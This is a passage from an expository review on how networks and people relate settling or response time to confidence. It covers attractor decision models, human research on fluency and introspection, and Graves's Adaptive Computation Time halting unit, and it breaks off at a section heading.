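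A false reading in the feedback loop would change the recall. If the controlling system overestimated how much the network was changing, it would raise the noise and could drive the network out of a stored pattern it had almost reached. An underestimate would keep the noise low and could let the network settle in a spurious state. Removing the controlling system would also change the states that follow, so it doesn't fit the definition of a separate monitor. This leaves open whether feedback of this kind could amount to same-order awareness.

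Feedback also makes it harder to find out how accurate the signal is. Suppose the input is a badly damaged copy of a stored pattern, which a network with constant low noise would slowly restore. Many units change at first, so the loop may raise the noise and make the recall fail. The early reading would then have predicted the failure correctly, but only by causing it. To find out what the reading tracks, an experimenter would have to record it with the loop disconnected and the noise held constant, then check which inputs the network recalls.

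## Settling time and confidence in decision networks

In a memory network the attractors are stored patterns, and fast settling suggests that the input resembles one of them. In a decision network each attractor corresponds to an answer, such as "left" or "right", and how long the network takes to reach one depends largely on how strongly the evidence favours it. People tend to be surer of decisions they make quickly. Decision time might contribute to confidence, or the two might be related only because both depend on the evidence.

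### Two populations that inhibit each other

Wong and Wang (2006), in *A Recurrent Network Mechanism of Time Integration in Perceptual Decisions*, reduced a simulated network of 2,000 neurons to two variables. The network models a monkey that watches dots on a screen, some moving together and the rest at random, and reports the shared direction with an eye movement. One population of neurons receives more input when the dots move left, and another when they move right. Each population excites itself and, through a group of inhibitory neurons, suppresses the other.

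Each population has one variable, S, the fraction of its slow excitatory channels (NMDA receptors) that are active. It changes according to

dS/dt = −S/τ + (1 − S)γr

The first term makes activity decay, with a time constant τ of 100 milliseconds. The second adds activity in proportion to the population's firing rate r, with γ = 0.641. The rate rises with the population's own S and with its input from the dots, and it falls as the other population's S rises. Both populations also receive noise.

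The network has made a choice when either population reaches a threshold firing rate, for example 15 spikes per second. Decision time runs from the start of the stimulus to that moment. The state is still moving towards its attractor then, so decision time isn't settling time in the strict sense.

A saddle lies between the two attractors. It is an unstable fixed point that attracts the state from some directions and repels it in others. *On the neural implementation of the speed-accuracy trade-off* (Standage, Blohm and Dorris, 2014) describes a decision as a process in which the state moves towards the saddle when the evidence appears, then away from it towards one of the attractors. The state moves slowly near the saddle, so a network whose slowest component decays in 100 milliseconds can accumulate evidence for much longer than that.

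On a fast trial, most of the dots move left. Both populations start at a low firing rate, but the left one receives much more input and soon fires faster. Its self-excitation widens the difference, and its inhibition keeps the right population's rate low. The left population reaches the threshold while the right one is still nearly silent.

On a slow trial, only a few dots move together, so the two inputs are almost equal. Both rates rise, neither population can suppress the other, and the state stays near the saddle while noise shifts the lead from one population to the other. Eventually one population's lead grows large enough for self-excitation to amplify it. The winner then reaches the same threshold as on the fast trial, but the loser tends to be more active at that moment.

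A simplified calculation shows how the strength of evidence affects the time. Leave out the noise, and let the difference between the populations start at zero, grow in proportion to itself with a time constant T, and receive a constant push b from the evidence. The time it takes to reach a size θ is

decision time = T ln(1 + θ/(bT))

When T is 100 milliseconds and θ is five times bT, the decision takes 179 milliseconds. With evidence a tenth as strong, it takes 393 milliseconds. The logarithm here comes from a small difference growing, while the similar one in the settling formula for contractions comes from a large distance shrinking.

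The saddle also helps explain why monkeys take longer to make errors than correct choices. An error requires noise to keep the state on the wrong side of the boundary between the attractors while the evidence pushes it back, so the state tends to spend longer near the saddle.

Decision time depends on more than the evidence. Standage and colleagues point out that stronger recurrent activity shortens the period over which a network can accumulate evidence, which suits conditions that favour speed over accuracy. A short decision time can therefore reflect an emphasis on speed as well as strong evidence.

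### Confidence as the gap between winner and loser

Berlemont, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Nonlinear neural network dynamics accounts for human confidence*, tested whether a network of this kind could reproduce people's confidence. Participants saw a striped disc for 100 milliseconds, tilted 0.2 to 1.6 degrees from vertical, and judged whether the tilt was clockwise or anticlockwise. In some blocks they only made this judgement, and in others a sound told them whether they were right. In the confidence blocks, they used a slider after each choice to rate their confidence from 0 (a pure guess) to 9 (complete certainty). The researchers excluded three of the nine participants, two for not completing the task correctly and one for performing very unevenly on the two directions.

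The researchers added an inhibitory signal to Wong and Wang's network that pushes both populations back towards low activity after each choice, so that the next trial can begin. They fitted a separate network to each of the six remaining participants, using only average response times and accuracy at each tilt, not confidence ratings or the order of trials.

They then took confidence to depend on the gap between the two populations' firing rates when the winner crosses the threshold:

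Δr = |r(clockwise) − r(anticlockwise)|

The winner is always at the threshold at that moment, so the gap varies only with the loser's activity. To turn gaps into ratings, the researchers divided them into ten levels, each occurring as often as the participant gave the corresponding rating. This guarantees that the simulated and real ratings have the same frequencies, so the evidence for the model comes only from how the ratings relate to speed and accuracy. Participants were faster and more accurate when they were more confident, and the networks reproduced the shape of both relationships for each person. Another model with mutual inhibition matched the response times only at intermediate levels of confidence.

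These networks have no mechanism for measuring time, and confidence depends only on the gap in activity between the winner and the loser. Weak evidence delays the winner and leaves the loser more active, so slow decisions go with low confidence even though decision time does not affect confidence in this model.

Berlemont and colleagues also found that participants responded about 2% faster after a high-confidence trial, after allowing for the previous response time and other factors. The simulated networks sped up by a similar amount. After a confident choice, more of the difference between the populations remains when the next disc appears, so the network's state starts deeper in the region that leads to the previous answer. If the next disc tilts weakly in the same direction, the network then reaches the threshold sooner.

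The analysis predicts little speeding up when the tilt is strong or in the opposite direction. When the researchers split the data into these four cases, only weak, repeated tilts showed a difference, with a p-value of 0.044. This is weak evidence, because one of four comparisons could easily fall just below 0.05 by chance. The networks also did not reproduce the tendency of slow responses to follow other slow responses. A race model in which the populations don't inhibit each other matched the effect of confidence less well, because it predicted that high confidence would slow some of the responses that came next.

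Leftover activity in the network speeds up the next trial, and the researchers calculate confidence from the same activity. No component of the network takes the gap as input, so the faster responses don't mean that the system uses its confidence to adjust its next decision. Changing the calculated number would change the simulated rating but not the next response.

### Does decision time itself lower certainty?

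Kiani, Corthell and Shadlen (2014), in *Choice Certainty Is Informed by Both Evidence and Decision Time*, argued that decision time contributes to certainty. Six people judged whether moving dots were going up or down. When they were ready, they made one eye movement to a horizontal bar above or below the dots. The bar they looked at showed which direction they had chosen, and where they looked along it showed how certain they were, from guessing at the left end to full confidence at the right. Reporting both in a single movement prevented participants from using extra evidence for the certainty report after they had chosen.

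Certainty rose with the strength of the motion, but at the same strength, slower responses were less certain. Because random dots vary from trial to trial, the researchers checked whether slow trials had simply contained less motion in the relevant direction. They replayed identical sequences of dots on some trials and measured the actual motion on others, and slower responses were still less certain in both cases. This was also true of errors, which took 13% to 65% longer than correct choices.

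When difficulty varies, response time can help people judge whether they are right. Suppose that people are right on 98% of easy trials and 60% of hard ones, but can't tell directly which kind they are facing. If 80% of their fast responses come from easy trials, they will be right on about 90% of fast responses. If only 10% of their slow responses come from easy trials, they will be right on about 64% of those. Participants were told after each choice whether it was right, so they could have learned how response time relates to accuracy.

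Kiani and colleagues formalised this with two accumulators, running totals of the evidence for each direction. The first to reach a bound determines the choice. The log odds that the choice is correct are then

ln [P(v, t | chosen direction) / P(v, t | other direction)]

where t is the decision time, v is the loser's total at that time, and each probability combines all the motion strengths. If the two accumulators were exact mirror images, v would be the same at every decision and only time would be informative. Their noise is only partly shared, so both v and t help. Time would be informative for another reason if people required less evidence the longer they deliberated, a hypothesis that Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*, tested by changing the cost of time.

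These results still don't show that decision time itself affects certainty, because anything that slows a decision might also lower certainty. Kiani and colleagues tried to add time without adding evidence. On half of the trials with the weakest motion (0% or 3.2% of the dots moving together), they replayed the previous 160 milliseconds of dots in reverse, which roughly cancelled the evidence from those frames. None of the five participants reported noticing anything unusual.

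The reversal lengthened response times by an average of 223 milliseconds. Accuracy at 3.2% motion didn't change detectably, although the pooled data were sufficient to detect a change of about 4.5 percentage points. Certainty fell significantly in four of the five participants, and by about as much as expected from the longer response times.

This is strong evidence that certainty can change when accuracy doesn't, but weaker evidence that a measurement of time causes the change. As Kiani and colleagues acknowledge, the reversal can't cancel noise in the brain. This noise continues to affect both accumulators during the added time, so the losing accumulator may have been in a different state when the decision ended. Kiani and colleagues also mention that the brain might use a quantity related to time, such as the rate at which evidence accumulates, instead of time itself.

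A social experiment shows that speed and confidence can change together without either causing the other. In *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence*, Esmaily, Zabbah and colleagues (2023) asked 27 people across two studies to judge moving dots with partners who, without their knowledge, were simulated by a computer. With a highly confident partner, participants responded faster and reported more confidence, but they were no more accurate. The researchers reproduced this in a two-population network by giving both populations the same extra input, which makes the winning population reach the threshold sooner and widens the gap between the two. The model defines confidence as the average gap over the 500 milliseconds of the stimulus, so populations that separate earlier produce higher confidence even though the model doesn't measure elapsed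 time.

To show that elapsed time itself affects confidence, an experiment would have to change the brain's estimate of that time while leaving the accumulators alone. If confidence depended only on the gap, it would stay the same. A less direct test would record both populations during the reversal experiment and check whether time still predicts certainty among trials that end with equal gaps. One could also simulate the reversal experiment in Berlemont and colleagues' networks. If the gap shrank enough to account for the loss of certainty, explaining the result wouldn't require an estimate of elapsed time.

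Brain imaging also gives some reason to treat speed and confidence as separate signals. *Effective connectivity predicts distributed neural coding of perceptual decision confidence* (2025) reports that connections between parietal and frontal regions were stronger for high-confidence decisions, while connections between frontal regions were stronger for fast ones. These are correlations across large brain areas, and they don't show whether one signal contributes to the other.

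### One network or two

So far the reader of confidence has been a calculation by researchers or an unspecified mechanism in the brain. *Neurodynamical theory of decision confidence* (Insabato, 2014) presents a model in which the reader is made of neurons. Insabato had published the model with Pannunzi, Rolls and Deco in 2010. The model simulates an experiment in which rats smelled a mixture of two odours, went left or right according to which was stronger, and then either waited for a reward or gave up and started again.

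The model has two attractor networks of 1,000 neurons each. The decision network has one population for each odour, and they compete as in Wong and Wang's model. The confidence network also has two competing populations. The "confident" population receives the combined output of both odour populations, while the "not confident" population receives a reference input that levels off at 40 spikes per second. The rat waits if the "confident" population wins and gives up if the other one does.

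A trial runs as follows:

1. One odour population wins, usually the one with more evidence.
2. The odour input continues. If it agrees with the choice, it raises the winner's firing rate further. If noise has produced an error, most of the input goes to the loser, and the winner fires less.
3. The combined output of the odour populations drives the confident population, which competes with its rival.
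4. The outcome determines whether the rat waits.

A clearer difference between the odours makes the confident population win more often on correct trials and less often on errors. When the odours are equally strong, it wins about 60% of the time. The confidence network is noisy too, so it can reject a correct choice or accept a wrong one.

Like Berlemont and colleagues' model, Insabato's bases confidence on firing rates rather than time, but it uses a different rule. Suppose the threshold is 15 spikes per second. If the loser is at 3 when the winner reaches 15, the gap is 12 and the sum is 18. If the loser is at 9, the gap is 6 and the sum is 24. A larger sum at the threshold therefore means less confidence. Insabato's rule needs a later reading, after the winner has passed the threshold and reached a rate that depends on whether the evidence supports it. To make this possible, he kept the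 odour input on throughout the trial, assuming that some form of working memory maintains it.

Timing could still contribute to later processing. Insabato also analysed recordings from 336 neurons in the premotor cortex of monkeys that were comparing the angles of two bars. In 49 of them, the firing rate depended on how easy the comparison was, whichever answer the monkey gave. He could analyse moment-to-moment changes in 28 of these. When the neuron switched from low to high activity contributed to this dependence in twelve, and the rate after the switch contributed in nine, with five showing both effects. A neuron that switches early has a higher average rate over a fixed period, so a later stage that averages activity would respond to differences in timing without measuring time.

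The confidence network fits the definition of a separate monitor. It sends nothing back to the decision network, so removing it would eliminate the decision to wait or give up without changing the choice of odour. *Neural Computations Underlying Phenomenal Consciousness* (2020) uses the same pair of networks to show that a simple system can perform a type of monitoring.

Other models don't need this extra network. Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, recorded from the parietal cortex of monkeys judging moving dots. On some trials, the monkeys could take a small, certain reward instead of risking an answer. The researchers found that the neurons involved in forming the decision also encoded certainty about it. Their firing tended to stay at an intermediate level on trials where the monkey took the certain reward. Insabato, Pannunzi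 and Deco (2017), in *Multiple Choice Neurodynamical Model of the Uncertain Option Task*, reproduced this with a single network in which the certain reward is a third option that competes with the other two. On this account, low confidence doesn't require a separate judgement about the decision.

More recent recordings strengthen the case that the deciding neurons contain the necessary information. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, found that activity in the parietal cortex shortly before a monkey reported its choice carried information about whether the choice was correct. This information could account for patterns in human confidence. The researchers call the finding surprising, which it would be if the winning neurons always reached exactly the same level before a choice.

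However, recordings like these can't show whether there is one network or two. A separate confidence network would have to get its information from the deciding neurons, so those neurons should carry the information on either account. Silencing the supposed confidence network is a better test. If an animal's choices stayed as accurate but no longer determined how long it was willing to wait, that would favour two networks.

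Some models don't fit either of these designs exactly. In *Confidence through consensus* (2016), many attractor networks judge the same evidence in parallel, and confidence depends on how far they agree. A readout has to compare the networks, but none of them monitors the others. The model in *Adaptive neurons compute confidence in a decision network* (2021) has a distinct group of confidence neurons that receives input from both choice populations and sends signals back to them. Removing this group would change the decision process, so it isn't a separate monitor in the strict sense.

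### When the decision changes after the threshold

Any model that reads confidence at the threshold assumes that the decision is over by then. But people sometimes change their minds afterwards. In one experiment, participants reported the direction of moving dots by pushing a handle towards one of two targets, and occasionally started towards one and turned to the other. The dots disappeared when the hand began to move, so the evidence that changed their minds must already have been on its way through the brain.

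Albantakis and Deco (2011), in *Changes of Mind in an Attractor Network of Decision-Making*, reproduced this behaviour with a two-population network. A choice occurs when one population reaches 44 spikes per second and leads the other by at least 10. The network keeps receiving evidence, and a change of mind occurs if the other population meets the same conditions within 380 milliseconds. That period covers the delay before the last evidence reaches the decision area and the time needed to start moving. Changes to the correct answer were most common at intermediate difficulty. Changes to the wrong answer were most common when the motion was weak and disappeared when it was strong.

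These reversals are possible because a network can cross the decision threshold before it settles. The first crossing already provides a winner, a decision time and a gap, from which a reader could calculate confidence. If the other population overtakes the winner 200 milliseconds later, that confidence applies to an answer the person has abandoned. A reader could instead wait until the winner had stayed ahead for some time, much as Huang and colleagues require the change in a looped language model's state to stay small. This would measure something closer to true settling but delay the confidence signal.

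Later evidence may also explain a disagreement between the human experiments. Berlemont and colleagues' participants became less confident in their wrong answers as the tilt became clearer, but five of Kiani and colleagues' six participants became more certain of theirs as the motion became stronger. Most models that use only the state of the accumulators predict a fall, and Berlemont and colleagues' networks produce one, so Kiani and colleagues take the rise as evidence against such models. But Berlemont and colleagues asked for the rating after the choice, when further processing could already have revealed an obvious mistake. Kiani and colleagues expected that asking for certainty separately from the choice might weaken or even reverse the rise they found. Collecting ratings both with the choice and after it, from the same people and with the same images, would show how much of the disagreement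 comes from timing.

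## Retrieval speed as a cue to what one knows in human memory

The decision experiments left open whether people's confidence depends on how long they took or on something else that varies with it. Research on memory gives clearer evidence that people treat the ease of their own thinking, which psychologists call processing fluency, as information. Retrieval fluency is how easily something comes to mind, and researchers measure it by how quickly people produce an answer, how often they do, or both.

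### Inferring what one knows

People can often tell that they know a name even when they can't recall it. Someone asked to name the principality between France and Spain may be unable to, but feel sure they would recognise the name in a list. This feeling of knowing predicts later recognition better than chance, though far from perfectly.

Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compared two explanations of the feeling of knowing. In the first, which he traces to the psychologist J. T. Hart, an internal monitor directly detects whether the answer is in memory. Koriat likens it to a computer's directory, which lists a file without opening it. In his own explanation, which has no such monitor, a person starts searching for the answer and various things come to mind, such as part of the name, a related fact or a different name. The feeling of knowing depends mainly on how much comes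 to mind and how easily.

The two explanations differ when the search brings up the wrong answer. If someone trying to recall Andorra thinks of Liechtenstein instead, a monitor could still detect that "Andorra" is in memory. On Koriat's account, the wrong name can strengthen the feeling of knowing just as the right one would, so the feeling is only as accurate as the material that comes to mind.

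Koriat tested this in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing* (1995). He sorted general-knowledge questions by how readily they brought any answer to mind and by how often that answer was right. The feeling of knowing was stronger for questions that readily brought answers to mind, whether or not people could recognise the right one. When those answers were usually wrong, people often greatly overestimated their chance of recognising the right one.

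### What retrieval speed reveals about the world

Koriat's cue includes the amount and vividness of what comes to mind as well as its speed, but *Fluency Heuristic* (Hertwig, Herzog and colleagues, 2008) concentrates on speed. The fluency heuristic is a rule for comparing two things by how quickly they come to mind. For example, someone who recognises the names of two cities guesses that the one they retrieve faster has the larger population. Large cities tend to appear in the news more often, and people retrieve names they meet often more quickly, so the rule works even for someone who doesn't know why.

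The researchers first measured how accurate the rule would be if people always followed it. They showed 160 students the names of American cities, German companies, musicians, athletes and billionaires, and timed how long each student took to indicate whether a name was familiar. For every pair of names that a student recognised, they checked whether the one recognised faster also ranked higher in population, revenue, record sales or wealth. They left out pairs whose times differed by less than 100 milliseconds. The name recognised faster ranked higher in 58% to 66% of pairs, depending on the category, and did so more often when the difference in time was larger. The times also include reading the name and pressing a key, so they reflect retrieval speed only roughly.

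To use the rule, people also have to detect which name came to mind faster. In a second experiment, 120 students responded to two names in turn and then indicated which response had been quicker. They were right 53% of the time, close to chance, when the difference was below 100 milliseconds, about three quarters of the time when it was above 100 milliseconds, and at least 86% of the time when it was above 700 milliseconds.

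In a third experiment, 80 students chose which of two names ranked higher. The table gives the results for the three categories common to all three experiments.

| | Cities | Companies | Musicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster name ranks higher | 66% | 58% | 58% |
| People identify the faster name | 78% | 77% | 74% |
| People choose the faster name as ranking higher | 74% | 63% | 68% |
| Same choice expected by coincidence | 59% | 53% | 52% |

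The last row matters because a student who ignored speed but knew something about cities would still often choose the faster name, since knowledge and speed both tend to favour the right answer. The students chose the faster name 10 to 16 percentage points more often than such a student would.

This doesn't prove that speed influenced their choices. People usually know more about a city whose name they recognise quickly, and they may have relied on that knowledge instead. The second experiment likewise doesn't prove that people perceive their own speed, because a student could have noticed that one name felt more familiar and inferred that they had recognised it faster.

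### When easy retrieval predicts poor recall

Retrieval speed is a useful cue only when it correlates with what a person is trying to judge. Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz (1998), in *The Mismeasure of Memory*, looked for cases where it doesn't. They asked students 20 general-knowledge questions and timed how long each answer took to come to mind. After each answer, the students estimated their chance of being able to write it down again in 20 minutes, on a blank sheet, without seeing the question. The students then spent ten minutes labelling maps of American states before the test.

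The researchers divided each student's answers into four groups by speed. The fastest group averaged 2.8 seconds and the slowest 10. Students gave their highest predictions of later recall to the fastest answers and their lowest to the slowest, but they later recalled the slowest answers best.

Benjamin and colleagues explain this by distinguishing knowledge of facts from memory of events. The final test required students to remember what they had answered earlier. A well-known fact comes to mind quickly, so answering the question leaves little to remember, whereas a long search is more memorable. The students seem to have missed this distinction and assumed that an answer that came easily once would come easily again.

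The predictions had little or no relation to recall, so they were not consistently backwards. Benjamin and colleagues measured the association between pairs of variables on a scale from −1 to 1. Slower answers went with lower predictions (−0.35) and slightly better recall (0.13), but the association between predictions and recall was −0.04, too small to distinguish from zero.

This experiment also leaves some doubt about whether speed itself raised the predictions. Students might have based their predictions on how well they knew each fact, which would also have made them answer faster. Benjamin and colleagues reply that well-known facts should then have been easier to recall later, and they were not. But their own explanation weakens this reply, because knowing a fact well shortens the search for it, which leaves a weaker memory of having answered.

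Their second experiment used lists of 13 unrelated words. Right after each list, students wrote down the words they remembered and predicted whether they would recall each one again at the end of the session. They tended to write the last few words on a list first, because those words were still in short-term memory. At the end, students recalled 49% of the words from the first quarter of their responses, compared with 60% to 62% of those in each later quarter. But they had given the first quarter about the same chance of recall as the next two, and had given the last quarter a lower chance, 42%, although they recalled 60% of those words.

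In a third experiment, the researchers controlled which items would be easy. Students saw five word pairs at a time and then tried to complete one of them. They did best on the fifth pair, which they had just seen, but by the end of the session they remembered fifth pairs worst. Students with below-average recall predicted that these pairs would be especially memorable. Those with above-average recall did not, which suggests that some people know a recent item's advantage is temporary and allow for it. People can therefore make different predictions from the same retrieval speed, depending on what they understand about its cause.

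### Fluency from an unnoticed source

A stronger test of whether people use fluency is to change it and see whether their judgments change too. Hertwig and colleagues did this in a fourth experiment. Fifty students decided whether each city name on a list had an odd or even number of syllables, which gave them practice in processing the names but no information about the cities. They then judged which of two cities was larger, in a series of pairs where only one name had been on the list.

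When students recognised both names, they chose the practised one 55% of the time. The effect is small, but the task was brief compared with years of encountering these names elsewhere. Practice also added to the fluency that the names already had. Cities that other students had recognised faster in earlier research were chosen in 55% of comparisons overall, and in 60% when they were also the practised city. Slower cities were chosen in 45% overall and 49% with practice. Students who were worse at remembering which names had been on the list seemed to be influenced more, as one would expect if people discount fluency once they know its source, but the evidence for this trend was weak (p = 0.06, one-sided).

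Fluency can also make something new seem familiar. In an experiment by Jacoby and Whitehouse (1989), cited by Koriat, people studied a list of words and then took a recognition test in which a word flashed just before each test word. When the flash was too brief to notice, people were more likely to claim that a new test word had been on the list if the flashed word matched it. The flash had made the test word easier to process, and they mistook this ease for a sign that they had studied the word. When people could see the flashed word clearly, a match made them less likely to claim this, presumably because they attributed the ease to the flash.

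The familiarity networks discussed earlier also accept some new patterns as old, but they do so when a new pattern resembles stored ones. In Jacoby and Whitehouse's experiment, the test word could be equally unlike the studied words in both conditions, but people processed it more easily in one of them. They used this ease as a signal about their own processing, and unless they had noticed the flash, they could not tell what had produced it.

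### What people notice about their own processing time

People can use fluency without knowing its source, so they may also use it without being able to report how long they took. In *Limits on Introspection*, Corallo, Sackur and colleagues (2008) asked people to estimate their response time after each trial. When people did one task at a time, their estimates closely followed the measured times. When two tasks overlapped, the estimates included none of the delay that the first task caused in the second.

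This delay appears when two stimuli, such as a tone and a symbol, come in quick succession and each needs its own response. The usual explanation is that people can perceive both at once but can choose only one response at a time, so they can't choose a response to the symbol until they have chosen one to the tone.

Bratzke and Bryce (2022), in *Subjective estimates of total processing time in dual-tasking*, repeated the experiment with 16 people. The symbol appeared 50, 250 or 1,250 milliseconds after the tone. Responses to the symbol were 255 milliseconds slower at the shortest interval than at the longest, but people's estimates were lower at the shortest interval, averaging 561 milliseconds compared with 683 at the longest.

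The same people were much better at estimating the length of the whole trial, from the tone to the last response. The average correlation between estimated and measured time was 0.70 for the whole trial and 0.24 for the response to the symbol. The participants apparently had information about how much time had passed but didn't attribute the waiting to the second task.

The order of the tasks explains why the estimates for the symbol went in the wrong direction. Half of the participants began by estimating whole trials, which do last longer when the interval is longer. When they later estimated the response to the symbol, they reported times 222 milliseconds longer at the longest interval than at the shortest. For those who estimated individual responses first, the difference was only 21 milliseconds. Each group had eight people, so this needs repeating, but it suggests that people estimated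 one duration using what they had learned about another.

Corallo and colleagues suggest that people's estimates follow the time during which central processing is available. If people only become aware of the symbol after deciding about the tone, they start timing late and leave the wait out of their estimate. In *Introspective reports of reaction times in dual-tasks reflect experienced difficulty*, Bryce and Bratzke (2014) argue that people may instead be judging how hard each task felt. Waiting delays the response to the symbol without making the task harder, so the estimate doesn't change.

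Bratzke and Bryce cite an experiment of their own that is hard to reconcile with late awareness. People reconstructed each trial on a timeline, and they missed the delay when the tone came first but noticed it when the symbol came first. If awareness of any second stimulus had to wait for the first decision, the order shouldn't matter. Bratzke and Bryce think memory may be part of the explanation.

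People also have trouble reporting when they made a decision. In *Subjective reports of stimulus, response, and decision times in speeded tasks* (2010), Miller and colleagues asked people to respond to a tone and then report when it had sounded, when they had decided or when they had pressed the key. They compared the reported decision times with measured response times and concluded that the reports were "not very accurate" but might be usable for some purposes.

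If people infer their response time from difficulty, a link between reported time and confidence doesn't show that they timed anything, because difficulty could determine both. Overlapping tasks could help to separate time from difficulty, because the overlap delays the response to the second stimulus without making the decision harder. An experimenter could ask people how confident they are in that response. If their confidence stayed the same despite the extra quarter of a second, it would have to depend on something other than the total time from stimulus to response, such as the time spent on the decision or how difficult it felt.

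## Adaptive computation time, a unit that learns when to stop

People seem to infer how long a task took them from cues such as difficulty. In a neural network, the link between the state and the processing time can be more direct, because training can shape the component that ends the loop. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) introduced a halting unit that learns how many updates to make on each input. The method is usually called ACT, and looped language models still use its stopping rule.

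### The stopping rule

An ordinary recurrent network updates its state once for each item in a sequence, such as a character of text, and then gives an output. With ACT, it can update its state several times before moving to the next item. A flag in the input marks the first update on each item, so the network can distinguish a new item from another update on the same one.

After each update, the halting unit computes

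h(n) = σ(w · s(n) + b)

where s(n) is the state after n updates, w and b are trained weights, and σ is the sigmoid, a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The network adds up these halting values and stops at the first step, N, where the running sum reaches 1 − ε. Graves set ε to 0.01, which makes the threshold 0.99. A sigmoid never quite reaches 1, so with a threshold of exactly 1 the network would always need at least two steps.

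The halting values also determine how much each step contributes to the result. Each step before the last has a weight equal to its halting value. The last step gets the remainder, R, which is 1 minus the sum of the earlier values, so the weights add up to 1. The network's output is the weighted average of the outputs at all N steps, and the state it carries to the next item is the weighted average of the states.

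Suppose the halting values are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5.

| Step | Halting value | Running sum | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

The sum passes 0.99 at step 4, so the network stops there with a remainder of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The last halting value only ends the loop, and any value of 0.19 or more would have given the same weights. Averaging the states also assumes that a mixture of states represents a mixture of what each one represents separately. *PonderNet* (2021), a probabilistic successor, avoids this assumption by averaging the losses of the separate steps.

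Changing a halting value can change the answer without changing the number of steps. If the first value were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the network would still stop at step 4, but the weights would be 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, and the next item would start from a different averaged state. The halting unit is therefore a separate monitor only within a single item. Removing it would leave the four states in the table unchanged but would change the states on every later item.

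### How training sets the halting values

Graves expected a network with no limit to keep updating for as long as it could, so he added a penalty called the ponder cost. For each item it equals N + R, which is 4 + 0.2 = 4.2 in the example. Training minimises

total loss = prediction error + τ × ponder cost

where τ is the price of computation. The experimenter has to choose τ by hand, and Graves found that the network's behaviour was quite sensitive to it.

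N is a whole number, so a tiny change in a halting value usually leaves N unchanged. As *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) points out, training can therefore reduce the ponder cost only through the remainder. Raising the third value in the example from 0.4 towards 0.59 shrinks the remainder and lowers the cost smoothly from 4.2 to about 4.01. At 0.59 the first three values add up to 0.99, so the network stops at step 3 and the cost drops to 3.6. Graves ignored these jumps by treating N as constant when calculating how to adjust the weights.

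A small increase in an early halting value moves that much weight from the last step to the earlier one. Per unit of weight moved, the total loss changes by

g₁ · (y(n) − y(N)) + g₂ · (s(n) − s(N)) − τ

where y(n) is the output at step n, and g₁ and g₂ measure how strongly the prediction error depends on the averaged output and the averaged state. Training raises the halting value if the result is negative and lowers it if the result is positive. Suppose that moving weight from step 4 to step 2 adds 0.05 to the error per unit moved. With τ at 0.01 the result is 0.04, so training lowers the value at step 2. With τ at 0.1 the result is −0.05, and training raises it.

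### Whether the unit reads convergence

The stopping rule doesn't compare successive states. The unit receives one state at a time, and its value doesn't have to rise as the changes between states get smaller. The unit could even ignore the state: if training set w to zero and b to a value that made every halting value 0.25, the network would take four steps on every input, whether or not its state had settled.

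The training formula contains a difference between states, although it compares step n with the last step rather than the next one. If the state has already settled by step n, the difference is close to zero, only −τ remains, and training raises the halting value, so the unit can learn to respond to convergence. But the difference matters only insofar as it affects the prediction error. Training still favours stopping when the state keeps moving without affecting the answer, and it can favour continuing when the state moves slowly in a direction that improves the answer. The unit also computes its halting value before the later states exist, so at best it can learn to predict from the current state what they would add.

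A designer can give a halting unit a measure of convergence as an input. Mathur, Pearlmutter and Plis (2026) do this in *Closing the Loop with Fixed-Point Self-Attention*, using a network that repeats the attention step inside each layer. Their halting unit receives the margin between the leading answers, the latest change in the state, and a measure of how widely attention is spread. It applies the same running sum and ponder cost. At a matched computing budget, this version took a median of 4 steps and scored 88.4 on a set of language tasks, compared with 5 steps and 88.0 for a version that stopped when the change fell below a fixed tolerance. Training still determines how much the unit relies on each input, so its value may not depend on convergence alone.

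### The experiments of 2016

Graves's experiments are old and used networks far smaller than current language models, but they show in detail where a trained halting unit uses its steps. He tested four artificial tasks and one on real text, training 20 networks at each setting of τ.

In the parity task, the network received 64 numbers at once. Between 1 and 64 of them were set to 1 or −1 and the rest to 0, and the network had to tell whether the number of ones was odd. A network limited to a single update was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ACT and a τ of 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5%. In the more successful networks, the number of steps grew roughly in line with the number of non-zero entries.

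The logic task required the network to apply up to ten logical operations in a row. Error fell from about 20% to almost zero when τ was 0.01 or less. Networks took more steps on harder inputs when there were five or more operations, but some took more than ten steps for a single operation. The number of steps was therefore an unreliable measure of difficulty, even in networks that solved the task. Graves suggested that these networks had learned one method for short sequences of operations and another for long ones.

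The results were neatest on addition, where the networks kept a running total of numbers with up to five digits and solved the task at every setting of τ. The number of steps rose roughly linearly with the number of digits, by about one step per digit in the most efficient networks.

In the sorting task, the network received up to 15 random numbers one at a time and then had to give their order. ACT cut the error from about 12% to about 6%, but the best networks used roughly nine times as much computation. Most of the extra steps came near the end of the list, when the network presumably made most of its comparisons.

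The last task was to predict the next character in Wikipedia text. ACT barely improved accuracy, but its extra steps followed a pattern. The networks took more steps at the spaces between words, and more still at commas and full stops. They also took extra steps at the opening brackets of markup tags. Graves suggested that the networks used these steps to predict the next word or clause.

The network did not take extra steps on unpredictable text, such as the digits of two ID numbers in one passage. Its prediction error was high there, and so was its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spread its predictions over the possible characters. Training discourages extra steps in such cases, because the training formula penalises each step and more computation can't reveal a random digit. In the decision networks described earlier, weak evidence led to slow decisions, so speed could serve as a sign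 of confidence. This network stopped quickly even when its predictions were very uncertain, so quick stopping would be a misleading sign of confidence.

The evidence on ID numbers comes from a plot of one passage processed by one network, but a later example is consistent with it. *Learning When to Halt With Adaptive Computation Time*, a talk by Graves, Vinyals and colleagues, showed how many steps a word-prediction network took at each word of a sentence about oil prices. The network took 6 steps at "losing", 3 at a dollar sign, where the next word was a price, and 2 at "per", where the next word was "cent". A network can thus take few steps when the next word is easy to guess and also when it is nearly impossible to guess.

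Graves did not report how much the states were still changing when the networks stopped. His results show that the halting unit responded to the structure of the input, but they can't show whether it did so by detecting convergence.

### Matching the method with a fixed number of steps

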